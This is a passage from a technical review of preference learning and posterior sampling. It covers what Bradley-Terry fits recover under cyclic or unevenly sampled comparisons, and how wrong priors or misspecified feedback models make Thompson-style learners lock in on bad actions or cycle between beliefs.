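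Preference learning could therefore have the same problem in principle. Very easy comparisons, on which every rater agrees, might act like the zero points when mixed with hard ones. With a fixed number of features, the posterior should still converge eventually. Grünwald and van Ommen did not test preference data, so their experiments do not show how long that would take.

Grünwald and van Ommen's evidence for lasting failure is also limited. They suspect that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many variables, but they have not proved this for linear regression. An earlier proof by Grünwald and Langford concerns a more artificial classification problem. Bochkina attributes the regression failure largely to the prior. But that analysis sets one prior parameter to 40, where the original experiments use 1/40, and Grünwald and van Ommen found that other priors mostly did not help.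 A tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight, did help.

### Which order does the Bradley-Terry fit recover?

To find the best-fitting reward function for preference data, it helps to separate what raters choose from what they get to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) do this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For each pair of responses i and j, let p_ij be the probability that raters prefer i, and let w_ij be the share of comparisons that involve this pair. They prove that, with unlimited data,

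Bradley-Terry loss = constant + Σ w_ij · KL( p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j) )

where the sum runs over all pairs, and the divergence is between the true and predicted chances of winning. Training therefore looks for the closest Bradley-Terry model, and an error on a common pair costs more than the same error on a rare one. (DPO performs a similar projection, with policies in place of rewards.)

The best fit has a simple property. For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap r_i − r_j is σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij. Raising r_i widens the gap between i and every other option, so at the minimum these slopes, weighted by w_ij, must sum to zero:

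Σ_j w_ij · σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j w_ij · p_ij, for every option i

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts option i will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. The fitted model matches every option's total wins, but it can be wrong about each individual pair.

If raters compare all pairs equally often, the learned order is the order of the Borda scores:

1. With equal weights, the right side is proportional to the option's Borda score.
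2. Cancel the weights and add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides. The left side becomes S(r_i), where S(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all options, including i itself.
3. S is the same increasing function for every option, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

This argument holds however the choices arise, even if they form cycles. It requires a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. It also requires that no group of options wins all its comparisons against the rest, because the best-fitting scores would then be infinite. A linear reward model has less freedom, so it matches only totals weighted by features.

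If both responses are drawn independently from the same policy, as they often are in RLHF, each pair appears in proportion to the product of the two responses' probabilities. The same argument then applies with these frequencies as weights, so the learner ranks responses by their chance of beating a random response from that policy. Changing the policy can therefore change the ranking.

Under some violations of Bradley-Terry, the learner still ranks the options correctly. Suppose choice probabilities are an increasing function of the gap in true scores, but not the logistic function. An option with a higher true score then does better against every opponent, so it has a higher Borda score. With evenly sampled pairs, the learner therefore recovers the correct order, although it gets the sizes of the gaps wrong.

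This protection can disappear when sampling is uneven. Suppose the raters from the earlier example, who blindly pick the left of two shuffled options 10% of the time, otherwise follow Bradley-Terry. Four responses have true rewards A = 4, B = 3.4, D = 1.7 and C = 0, and raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. A beats C 93% of the time, so the learner infers a gap of 2.65 between them. D beats C 81% of the time, and B beats D at the same rate, so the learner infers a gap of 1.46 for each pair, or 2.91 in total between B and C. It therefore ranks B above A. This happens because random picks shrink large gaps more than small ones, and A's position depends on one large gap while B's depends on two smaller ones.

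Sampling every pair equally often does not guarantee that the learner ranks the options as majorities would. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C. But B's Borda score is 70% and A's is 55%, so the learner puts B first. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not strong stochastic transitivity. If the strong version holds, the Borda order cannot contradict the majority order.

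### A cycle with one rare comparison

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair is sampled equally often, each option has a Borda score of 50%, so the learner gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either option winning in every pair.

The credible intervals have the correct width here because V happens to equal D. After a million comparisons, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B is about 0.01 wide and centred close to zero. The learner's posterior therefore puts almost all its probability on A and B being about equally good, although raters prefer A 70% of the time.

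Now suppose that raters almost never compare A with C. The fit can match the other two pairs almost perfectly, with a gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 1.69, so the learner predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. The true figure is 30%. Changing which pair is rare changes the winner:

| Rare pair | Learned order | Prediction for the rare pair | Truth |
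|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A wins 84% | A wins 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B wins 84% | B wins 30% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C wins 84% | C wins 30% |

The raters have the same preferences in every row. A developer who checks the fit against new data from the same source will find almost nothing wrong, because the model predicts the common pairs correctly and the rare pair barely appears.

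Comparing A with C half as often as each of the other pairs is enough for the learner to rank A first and predict that A beats C 60% of the time. If raters compare A with C a tenth as often, the prediction rises to 78%. If they compare A with C more often than the other pairs, the order reverses to C, B, A.

Sampling from a policy has a similar effect. If the policy produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, B ranks first because it usually beats C, the most common response. If training then makes B the most common and developers collect new comparisons, A ranks first. Once A is the most common, C ranks first. Repeated rounds of training and comparison can therefore send the system around the cycle.

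### When does a reward function fit the data?

Pukdee and colleagues also ask which datasets a Bradley-Terry model can represent exactly. They consider triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. One sufficient condition is that, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent. If p₊ and p₋ are their distributions, the reward is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

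Developers can make the Bradley-Terry model fit exactly by having one model write all the "good" responses and another write all the "bad" ones. The reward then measures which model probably wrote a response. A response that the "good" model writes three times as often as the "bad" one gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not people like it. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the reward reflects human preferences.

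Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong violations of independence are a warning sign, for instance when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one. This check can raise false alarms. If raters only ever compare y₁ with y₂, knowing the chosen response reveals the rejected one, so the two are completely dependent. Yet some reward gap will match any win rate between 0 and 1 for that pair. By the theorem's converse, any Bradley-Terry preferences could also have come from some independent dataset, but the actual dataset may not be independent.

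Researchers tested whether the learner converges to the closest model by simulating preferences over 16 items. They altered a Bradley-Terry process so that no reward function could explain it, while keeping the best-fitting reward function the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned rewards was 0.07 for the altered process and 0.10 for the original. The average error in predicted choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points for the altered process and 2.8 for the original. This supports the theory, but it does not show that misspecification does not harm the learned rewards, because the alteration was chosen to keep the best-fitting reward function fixed.

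They then study how quickly the fit improves with data. Two quantities matter: the margins, meaning the reward gaps between responses, and the connectivity of the comparisons. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of candidate reward functions f and g, of

(average squared difference between the gaps under f and under g, on compared pairs) / (variance of f − g on test responses)

When connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree on the compared pairs but disagree widely on the test responses. The bound on the squared error in reward gaps is proportional to 1/connectivity. Large margins help because they make a moderate error less likely to reverse the ranking of two responses.

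In simulations, very easy or very hard rejected responses lowered connectivity. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The researchers also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%, and the models trained on two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, reached 74% and 75%.

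Four datasets are weak evidence, and the last two do not fit the pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy was no lower. The test labels also came from another reward model, which gives each response a single score, so they could not contain cycles.

Connectivity does not protect against cyclic preferences either. In the three-option example, removing the comparisons between A and C only halves the connectivity, since B still links the two. The bounds assume that some reward function generated the choices, in which case inferring the preference between A and C from their comparisons with B would give the right answer. Pukdee and colleagues extend the bounds to classes that leave out the true reward function, but they still assume that one generated the choices.

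### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Because the fit matches total wins, a few comparisons can decide the order of two options that are nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena can change which model ranks first.

Testing the removal of every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the score difference between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order changes. The reported reversals are therefore real, though the method can miss others.

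This is a worst case, since the method removes the votes that matter most. Removing the same number at random would rarely have any effect. The result is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the ranking of two closely matched chatbots would be fragile even if the model were exactly right. Accurate credible intervals would show such a near tie, but if the learner treats related votes as independent, its intervals can be too narrow to show it.

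Rankings based on AI judges were no more or less fragile overall than those based on human votes. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench used expert raters and carefully written prompts.

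## How much does a wrong prior cost a learner that samples from its posterior?

A posterior sampler gets feedback only on the actions it chooses, so its prior affects which mistakes it can discover. Even with a correct feedback model, a wrong prior can cause large losses. The loss is small if the prior is very close to the true distribution of cases and the task is short. The learner also eventually recovers from a bad prior if that prior gave the truth some probability, but this can take longer than any real deployment.

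### Two guarantees for learning from comparisons

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe is the first regret bound for reinforcement learning from preferences. In each round their algorithm draws two hypotheses from the posterior, each covering both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. It computes the best policy for each hypothesis, runs both policies, and asks the user which of the two clips is better. In an environment with S states and A actions, regret over T steps eventually grows no faster than

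S · √(2 · A · T · log A)

with probability 1 − δ. For RiverSwim, a test environment with six states and two actions, this is about 10√T. The bound is asymptotic, so it promises nothing for any particular T.

The theorem assumes that a clip's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, and that the chance of preferring a clip rises linearly with its reward advantage. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight for small gaps but not for large ones. At a gap of 1, the line tangent to the curve at zero gives 75% where Bradley-Terry gives 73%, and at a gap of 2 it gives 100% where Bradley-Terry gives 88%. The proof therefore does not cover Bradley-Terry, though the algorithm also did well in simulations with logistic choices.

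Bradley-Terry raters do fit the assumptions of Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. Their algorithm draws one hypothesis per round and compares a clip from the resulting policy with a clip from the previous round's policy. With high probability,

Regret(T) = O( h · √(d · T · β) )

where h is the number of steps in a clip and d is a relative of the eluder dimension in Wu and colleagues' bound. β grows with the logarithm of the size of the candidate class and with κ², where κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the choice curve. The learner must know the curve, the truth must be among its candidates, and the class must also contain the results of the algorithm's planning calculations.

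This bound is weaker than it looks because Feng and Fu understate κ, to which it is proportional. They give κ as 2 for Bradley-Terry, but the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/4, so κ must be at least 4. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the correct value for clips of h steps is 2 + e^h + e^(−h), or about 22,000 for ten steps. They also note that for a finite list of candidates their method may only give regret proportional to T, which is no guarantee.

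### Where the proofs use the prior

Both papers bound regret averaged over cases drawn from the learner's own prior. The proof by Feng and Fu shows why this matters:

1. The regret in a round is the value of the truly best policy minus the value of the policy that the learner ran.
2. Given the feedback so far, the sampled hypothesis and the truth have the same distribution. On average, the best policy therefore looks exactly as good in the sample as it is in reality.
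3. So the average regret equals the value that the sample predicts for the chosen policy, minus that policy's real value. The learner is running this policy, so feedback exposes the error and shrinks it.

If the prior is wrong, the second step fails. A learner that underrates the best option can settle on a mediocre one and predict its value perfectly. Its observations then never correct the mistake, so it keeps choosing the mediocre option and loses reward in every round.

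Theorems that hold "for any prior" usually still assume that the cases are drawn from the learner's prior. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options and sees a numerical reward each time. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that posterior sampling has an average regret of at most 14√(TK) over T choices whatever the prior, as long as the cases come from that prior. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, give the extreme example of a learner that is certain of one case, which has zero regret by this measure because the average covers only that case.

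A bound on regret averaged over the prior also gives a bound for a single true case. If the prior gives that case probability p, regret in it is at most the average regret divided by p, because regret in the other cases is never negative. More generally, if the prior never understates the probability of a case by more than a factor c, the true average regret is at most c times the original bound. Overstating a case's probability weakens this guarantee only by taking probability away from other cases.

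The conversion can be very loose. With two options and p = 0.01, Bubeck and Liu's bound becomes informative only after about four million rounds. For two options and two candidate cases, Liu and Li prove a tighter bound, of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They construct problems in which regret is this large, up to constant factors. Lowering p from 50% to 1% therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about seven.

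### A bound for short tasks

The usual reassurance about priors is the "grain of truth" condition. If the prior gives the true case any positive probability, a Bayesian learner should approach the best policy over a very long horizon. This is little help to a news site that has a few chances to recommend an article before a new user leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, therefore ask how much a learner with a slightly wrong prior loses compared with one that has the right prior. Over H rounds,

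loss ≤ 2 · H² · ε · B

where B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two options. ε is the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from one case to another creates a distance of 0.01.

With H = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. The bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/(2H), because it is then no smaller than the largest possible loss. This threshold is 0.05 for ten rounds and 0.0005 for a thousand.

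The proof compares two posterior samplers facing the same cases, one with each prior:

1. A posterior sampler acts on a single draw. If two posteriors are a distance x apart, the probabilities of any action differ by at most x.
2. The two posteriors are on average at most 2ε apart in any round. The priors differ by ε, and the probabilities that they imply for the feedback differ by at most another ε. On some histories the posteriors are much further apart, but those histories are rare.
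3. Adding up the rounds, the complete histories of the two learners differ in distribution by at most 2Hε.
4. When the histories do differ, the loss is at most HB, the most that anyone could lose in H rounds.

The second step requires both learners to use the correct feedback model, so that the same case leads to the same distribution of feedback. The proof doesn't require the learner to see its rewards, so it should also work for comparisons. The bound is proportional to the number of posterior draws used to choose each action, so it would double for an algorithm that draws two hypotheses per round, like Dueling Posterior Sampling.

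Some Bayesian algorithms lack the stability in the first step. Suppose a learner always picks a certain option if its prior gives any probability to that option being best. Lowering this probability from one in a billion to zero changes every choice the learner makes.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the H² factor is unavoidable in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, some pairs of priors produce a loss of about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. The proof requires far more options than rounds and an ε far below 1/H.

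An example shows how such a small difference can matter so much. Suppose one of a million options gives a reward of 1 per round and the others give nothing. There is also an "index" option, whose tiny reward encodes which option is the good one. The correct prior gives probability 0.001 to a different case, in which the index option is the best. The wrong prior gives this case probability zero, so ε = 0.001.

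With the correct prior, a posterior sampler tries the index option about once in a thousand rounds, in case it is the best. Trying it nearly always reveals the good option, which the learner can use from then on. Over 100 rounds, this learner earns about 4.8 more than the one with the wrong prior, which never tries the index option, against an upper bound of 20.

Posterior sampling tries an option only if it might be best, never because it is informative, so the learner with the correct prior benefits by accident. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a similar problem with 20 options, including four that quickly revealed the situation but never gave high rewards. Posterior sampling never chose those four, while an algorithm that looks one step ahead did and performed much better.

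Developers can reduce ε by estimating the prior from earlier tasks. In the two settings that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the number of earlier tasks that guarantees a given accuracy grows as 1/ε². To keep the loss at the same share of the total reward, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/H, so doubling a task's length quadruples the number of earlier tasks the guarantee requires. Correlations between rewards also matter. In a simulation with two groups of three related options, a learner that estimated only the average rewards levelled off well below one that also estimated the correlations.

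### A bound that does not grow with the horizon

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, measure the error in the prior by KL divergence instead. For K options with independent rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

regret per round ≤ √( K · log K / (2T) ) + √( (K/2) · KL(true prior ‖ learner's prior) )

where the priors describe a single option. The first term is the usual cost of learning and fades with time. The second is the price of the wrong prior, and it stays the same however long the task lasts. With two options and a divergence of 0.01, it is 0.1 per round. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the approach to problems where each round brings a new context, as each prompt does for a chatbot.

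This does not contradict the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues. KL divergence is infinite if the learner rules out something that can happen, as in the index example, where total variation distance is only 0.001. The options in that example are also not independent, because one carries information about the rest.

### The good option that the learner never tries

Cai and colleagues give an example in which a wrong prior causes a constant loss per round. In its simplest form, the learner knows that a safe option succeeds 50% of the time. A risky option succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time. These two cases are actually equally likely, but the learner's prior gives the 75% case a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of rounds.

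The learner chooses the risky option only when it draws the 75% case from its posterior. This has probability 1/T² in each round, so the chance that it happens in any of T rounds is at most 1/T. With T = 1,000, the learner has a 99.9% chance of never trying the risky option. In half of all cases it therefore loses 0.25 successes per round, which makes the average loss across all cases about 125 successes. A learner with the correct prior would try the risky option in about half of the early rounds and soon find out whether it was good.

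Cai and colleagues use this example to argue that the second term of their bound cannot fade with time. The example only partly supports this, because its prior gets worse as T grows. At T = 1,000 the bound allows a loss of about 1.8 per round, more than the maximum possible. If the prior gave the 75% case a fixed positive probability, the loss per round would eventually fade. Still, a developer has only one T, and a confident model could easily assign a one-in-a-million probability to something that is true half the time.

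### Why the data may never correct the prior

The same prior would do little damage if the learner did not choose its data. Suppose the 75% case is true but the learner starts with odds of a million to one against it. Each success of the risky option triples the odds in its favour, since 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each failure divides them by three. The 75% case becomes the more probable one once there have been 13 more successes than failures. This would take about 26 rounds on average if the learner saw one result from the risky option in every round.

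A learner that sees only the results of its own choices waits a million rounds on average before it first tries the risky option. If that try succeeds, it waits about another 330,000 rounds before the next. The data it collects about the safe option in the meantime do not change the posterior, because both cases predict them equally well.

The cost therefore depends on how the prior probability compares with the length of the task:

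| Prior probability that the risky option is good | Average wait before the first try | Chance of no try in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never tries | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 rounds | 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 0.004% |
| 50% | 2 rounds | Practically zero |

If the prior gives the truth zero probability, no evidence can raise it. A tiny positive probability satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, so the learner eventually recovers. That probability is also unlikely to fall much further. Liu and Li show that if the feedback model is right, the average of one divided by the posterior probability of the truth stays constant. TheIR result implies that the posterior probability of the truth then has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

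With a diffuse prior, which spreads probability widely, the learner tries everything plausible early on. Many theorems about posterior sampling in individual cases assume such a prior, often a uniform one, as Liu and Li note in their review of earlier work. Dueling Posterior Sampling is similarly protected because its prior over rewards is normal, which rules nothing out, and because it widens the distribution it samples from. Novoseller and colleagues use these two properties to prove that any neglected action will eventually look worth trying in some draw.

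Diffuse priors increase regret when there are many options. With a correct prior, a posterior sampler running for T rounds tries an option less than once on average if the option's prior probability of being best is below 1/T. Suppose there are 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, and only ten options are above that threshold. According to Cai and colleagues, screening out the other 990 lowers the bound on regret per round from 0.59 to 0.16. But if the prior wrongly puts a good option below the threshold, screening removes it.

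Approximate computation makes confident priors more dangerous. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that under some bad priors, an arbitrarily small error in the posterior leads to regret proportional to T. In the proof, the approximation leaves out every case in which the better option wins. Those cases had so little probability that removing them barely changes the posterior, but the learner then picks the worse option in every round. Large neural networks can only approximate a posterior, so a developer cannot count on the approximation to keep a one-in-a-million possibility.

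In preference learning, comparisons that include responses the learner didn't choose can provide the missing evidence. A fixed dataset provides it for every response it covers. The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues also provides it, because half of its responses come from the reference policy. Feng and Fu draw both clips from the learner's own recent policies, so a response that the prior gives almost no chance of being good may never be compared.

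### What "arbitrary prior" means in a 2026 theorem

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, September 2026) proves that posterior sampling achieves the best possible growth rate of regret under arbitrary priors. For n episodes of h steps each, the bound is of order √(S · A · h³ · n), up to logarithmic factors and a term that matters only early on. Earlier proofs either gave a worse rate or needed extra assumptions, such as independence between the learner's beliefs about different states. Goo and Hong allow any correlations between these beliefs and do not require the prior to put a minimum probability near the true model.

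The theorem allows an "arbitrary" prior but assumes that the true model is drawn from it, so the prior can have any shape as long as it is correct. The proof begins with the same match between sample and truth that Feng and Fu use. The theorem also assumes exact posterior sampling, and it covers numerical rewards but not comparisons.

If a wrong prior understates no case's probability by more than a factor of c, regret is at most c times the bound for a correct prior. A prior that is off by a factor of two therefore at most doubles the bound. In the risky-option example with T = 1,000, the prior assigns a probability of one in a million to a case whose true probability is one half, so c is 500,000.

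## What happens when a posterior sampler's feedback model is wrong?

A posterior sampler with a bad prior can still recover if one of its candidate models is true. If the feedback model is wrong, there may be no true candidate. With fixed data, the posterior usually settles on the best-fitting wrong model. But a posterior sampler's actions affect the data it gets, and different false candidates can fit best after different actions, so its choices affect which candidate becomes most probable. It can settle permanently on a bad action or never settle on any action.

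### Two actions and two false models

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies everything that can happen in a simple case. A learner repeatedly chooses between two actions and observes a numerical reward, whose mean depends on the action and whose variance is 1. It considers two models, both false, each predicting an average reward for each action. The reward is the only feedback, so a false model of the rewards is also a false feedback model.

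Suppose model one predicts 0.8 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2, while model two predicts 0.2 and 0.6. Action 1 is then best under model one, and action 2 is best under model two. A posterior sampler draws one of the models and takes the action that is best under it, so it takes action 1 with probability π, the probability it currently assigns to model one.

Let S = log(π/(1 − π)) be the log-odds of model one. Each observed reward moves S up or down by a random amount, so S follows a random walk. The average step, or drift, depends on the action:

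drift = (m₁ − m₂) · (g − (m₁ + m₂)/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two models' predictions for the action, and g is its true average reward. The drift equals model two's KL divergence from the truth minus model one's, so it is positive when model one's prediction is closer to the truth. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drifts under actions 1 and 2, the average step at belief π is πΔ₁ + (1 − π)Δ₂.

If both models recommended the same action, the learner would always take it, and the posterior would behave as it does with fixed data. When they disagree, the signs of the two drifts determine which of three regimes applies:

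| True averages | Drift under action 1 | Drift under action 2 | Regime | Long-run loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.04 | Self-confirming | 0 or 0.4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | +0.12 | +0.04 | Uniform dominance | 0 |
| 0.48 and 0.42 | −0.012 | −0.008 | Uniform dominance | 0.06 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | −0.06 | +0.04 | Self-defeating | 0.06 |

The self-confirming and self-defeating regimes occur only if both models are false. A true model has zero divergence under every action, so no action can produce evidence against it on average.

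### Locking in on the wrong action

In the self-confirming regime, each model's recommended action produces evidence for that model. Suppose the true average rewards are 0.9 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2. The first is much closer to model one's prediction of 0.8 than to model two's 0.2, while the second is closer to model two's 0.6 than to model one's 0.2. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to one model or the other, each with positive probability. If it converges to model two, the learner eventually takes action 2 in every round, losing an average of 0.4 per round compared with action 1. Because it no longer tries action 1, it gets no further evidence that model two badly underestimates that action's reward.

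The chance of locking in on model two depends on the prior. If we approximate the example's random walk as a continuous diffusion, a learner that starts with even odds locks in on model two about 11% of the time. The chance rises to about half if the prior gives model one a probability of 10%, and to about 80% if it gives model one 1%. The effect of such priors would eventually fade with a correct feedback model, but here it can be permanent, even though neither model starts with zero probability.

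One of the paper's appendices gives the probability of ending up with model one as −Δ₂/(Δ₁ − Δ₂), or 1/7 in this example, which conflicts with the main theorem. The formula actually gives the belief in model one at which the average step is zero. The log-odds tend to rise when that belief is above 1/7 and fall when it is below, but chance can move it past 1/7 in either direction.

Economists call each of the two end states a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The term describes a combination of an action and a belief that meets two conditions:

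- The action is the best one according to the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to the models that best fit the data this action produces.

Action 2, together with certainty in model 2, meets both conditions. The definition does not require the model to be accurate about actions the learner no longer takes, so the learner can do very badly at an equilibrium.

The drifts depend only on the truth and the models, so they are the same for other decision rules based on the posterior. But a rule can change how often the learner takes each action. In the example, a learner that took action 1 in more than a seventh of rounds, whatever it believed, would escape model two, because its log-odds would rise on average even when it was almost certain of model two.

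### When one model always fits better

Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, and the posterior converges to it from any prior that gives it some probability. Long-run regret is then zero only if that model recommends the better action, but the main table in Dai and colleagues' paper lists it as zero without this condition. If the true averages are 0.48 and 0.42, model 2 fits both actions slightly better but recommends action 2, even though action 1 is better. The learner then loses 0.06 per round forever. A more general table in the paper's appendix allows for this case.

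### Beliefs that never settle

In the self-defeating regime, acting on a model produces evidence against it. Suppose the true average rewards are 0.4 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2. Acting on model one means taking action 1, for which it predicts 0.8, but 0.4 is closer to model two's prediction of 0.2. Acting on model two means taking action 2, for which it predicts 0.6, but 0.3 is closer to model one's prediction of 0.2. As the learner becomes more confident in either model, it acts on that model more often and collects more evidence for the other one.

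Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior never converges to a single belief. Instead, the probability of finding it in any given range approaches a fixed value. They do not give a formula for how often the learner takes each action, but the drifts determine it. In the long run the average step must be zero, so if α is the share of rounds in which the learner takes action 1,

α · (−0.06) + (1 − α) · 0.04 = 0

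and α is 40%. The learner takes the worse action 60% of the time, at a cost of 0.1 each time, so its average loss is 0.06 per round. More data does not reduce this loss.

The instability is hard to see from the posterior at any one moment. Under the same diffusion approximation, this learner's posterior puts more than 90% probability on one of the two false models about half the time.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the regimes with a monopolist that is unsure whether demand is high or low and misjudges how sensitive buyers are to price. If it underestimates their sensitivity, a high price can sell less than either of its models predicts. This favours the low-demand model, under which a low price is best. The low price can then sell more than either model predicts, which favours the high-demand model, so the firm can switch between prices indefinitely. If it overestimates their sensitivity,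 this cycle cannot occur, and either the firm locks in on one price or one model dominates.

### More than two models

With more models, each recommended action shifts the log-odds in its own direction, and the average step is the average of these shifts, weighted by the posterior probabilities. If no weights make the shifts cancel, the posterior cannot stay spread over all the models. If some weights do, the learner may keep switching among all the models or may still rule some out. Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions for each outcome, but these conditions don't cover every case.

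The same analysis then applies to the models that remain, so a learner can rule out most of its candidates and cycle among the rest. If the pushes come from a symmetric random distribution, the chance that some set of weights makes them cancel is 2^(1−m) for m models, which is one half for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. Large sets of models should therefore usually shrink if the pushes are random, but the learner could still cycle among the few that remain.

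In an earlier paper with the same title, Dai (2025) proved that a model's posterior probability falls exponentially fast if it fits worse than another model under every action. That paper bounds average regret only by a constant, which adds little because average regret can never exceed the largest gap between two actions.

### What carries over to comparisons

These theorems are about rewards that the learner observes directly, so applying them to preference learning is an inference. The mechanism seems to carry over. The best-fitting reward function depends on how often raters compare each pair, and a posterior sampler chooses the pairs, so it influences which wrong model fits best.

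This could cause lock-in even if the true reward function is a candidate. Suppose, for example, that response A has a reward of 2, response B a reward of 1, and a reference response a reward of 0. Raters follow Bradley-Terry with a sharpness of 0.5, but the learner assumes 1. Its two candidates are the true reward function and a false one that gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 0.5. In each round the learner draws one candidate, and a rater compares that candidate's highest-scoring response with the reference.

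| Response compared with the reference | Actual win rate | Predicted by the true reward function | Predicted by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| B | 62% | 73% | 62% |

Each comparison of A with the reference shifts the log-odds towards the true reward function by 0.028 on average. Each comparison of B with the reference shifts them towards the false one by the same average amount, because the learner's assumption about sharpness makes the true reward function predict too many wins. This is the self-confirming pattern, so the learner could end up choosing B forever. Dai and colleagues prove their result for continuous rewards, which does not strictly cover yes-or-no answers, but they note that the regimes do not depend on rewards being normally distributed.

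The example is fragile. Adding a third candidate reward function, with rewards of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, would match the raters exactly, because halving the rewards makes up for the wrong sharpness. Comparing A directly with B would also help, because raters prefer A 62% of the time, which is closer to the 73% predicted by the true reward function than to the 38% predicted by the false one. Dueling Posterior Sampling would make this comparison whenever its two draws differ. With many candidates and responses, however, an algorithm isn't guaranteed to compare the right pair.

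Cyclic preferences can produce something like the self-defeating regime, with repeated rounds of training and comparison sending the system around the cycle.

A learner can also choose each comparison to maximise expected information gain, as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes for robots. This saves effort but does not fix a reward class that is too small. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model with carefully chosen queries stalled at a preference error above 10%, while a Gaussian process, which can fit many more shapes of reward function, kept improving.

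### Guarantees that allow a small error in every reward

Some algorithms are guaranteed to lose only a limited amount per round when the model is slightly wrong. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, study a bandit with k actions, each described by d known features. A linear function of the features predicts every action's average reward to within ε. Over T rounds, their algorithm has

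regret ≤ C · [ √(d · T · log(kT)) + ε · √d · T · log T ]

where C is a constant. The first term is the usual cost of learning. The second is the price of the wrong model, and it grows at least in proportion to T, so the average loss per round does not fade.

The algorithm tests a carefully chosen set of actions, drops those that look clearly worse, and repeats the process on the rest with more tests. The factor √d arises because the learner estimates untested actions from tested ones, and the model's errors can add up. If rewards had no noise, the learner could test about 4d · log log d + 16 actions and choose one within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, it would need about 630 tests and lose at most about 0.30, even with millions of actions. Guaranteeing a loss close to ε can require a number of tests that grows exponentially with d.

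Ordinary prediction avoids this problem because the model's error adds only about ε to the typical prediction error when test cases come from the same source as the training data. A learner that picks the highest-scoring action is exposed to the largest error instead of the average one.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) achieves nearly the same growth rate when the available actions change from round to round and ε is unknown. It also defines ε as an average over the rounds, so a few badly modelled cases loosen the bound less. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) still includes a penalty for misspecification at every step.

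None of these guarantees covers posterior sampling, which can lose far more than ε per round. Suppose the true average rewards of actions 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.5. Model one predicts 0.9 and 0.48, so it is never off by more than 0.02. Model two predicts 0.2 and 0.51. Rewards from action 2 slightly favour model two, so this is again the self-confirming regime, and the learner can lock in to action 2 and lose 0.4 per round forever. If the two models start out equally probable, the chance of this is well under 1%, but it grows as the prior probability of model one falls. In this example, a small error makes lock-in less likely but does not reduce the loss per round once it happens.

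### Guarantees that allow a limited number of false answers

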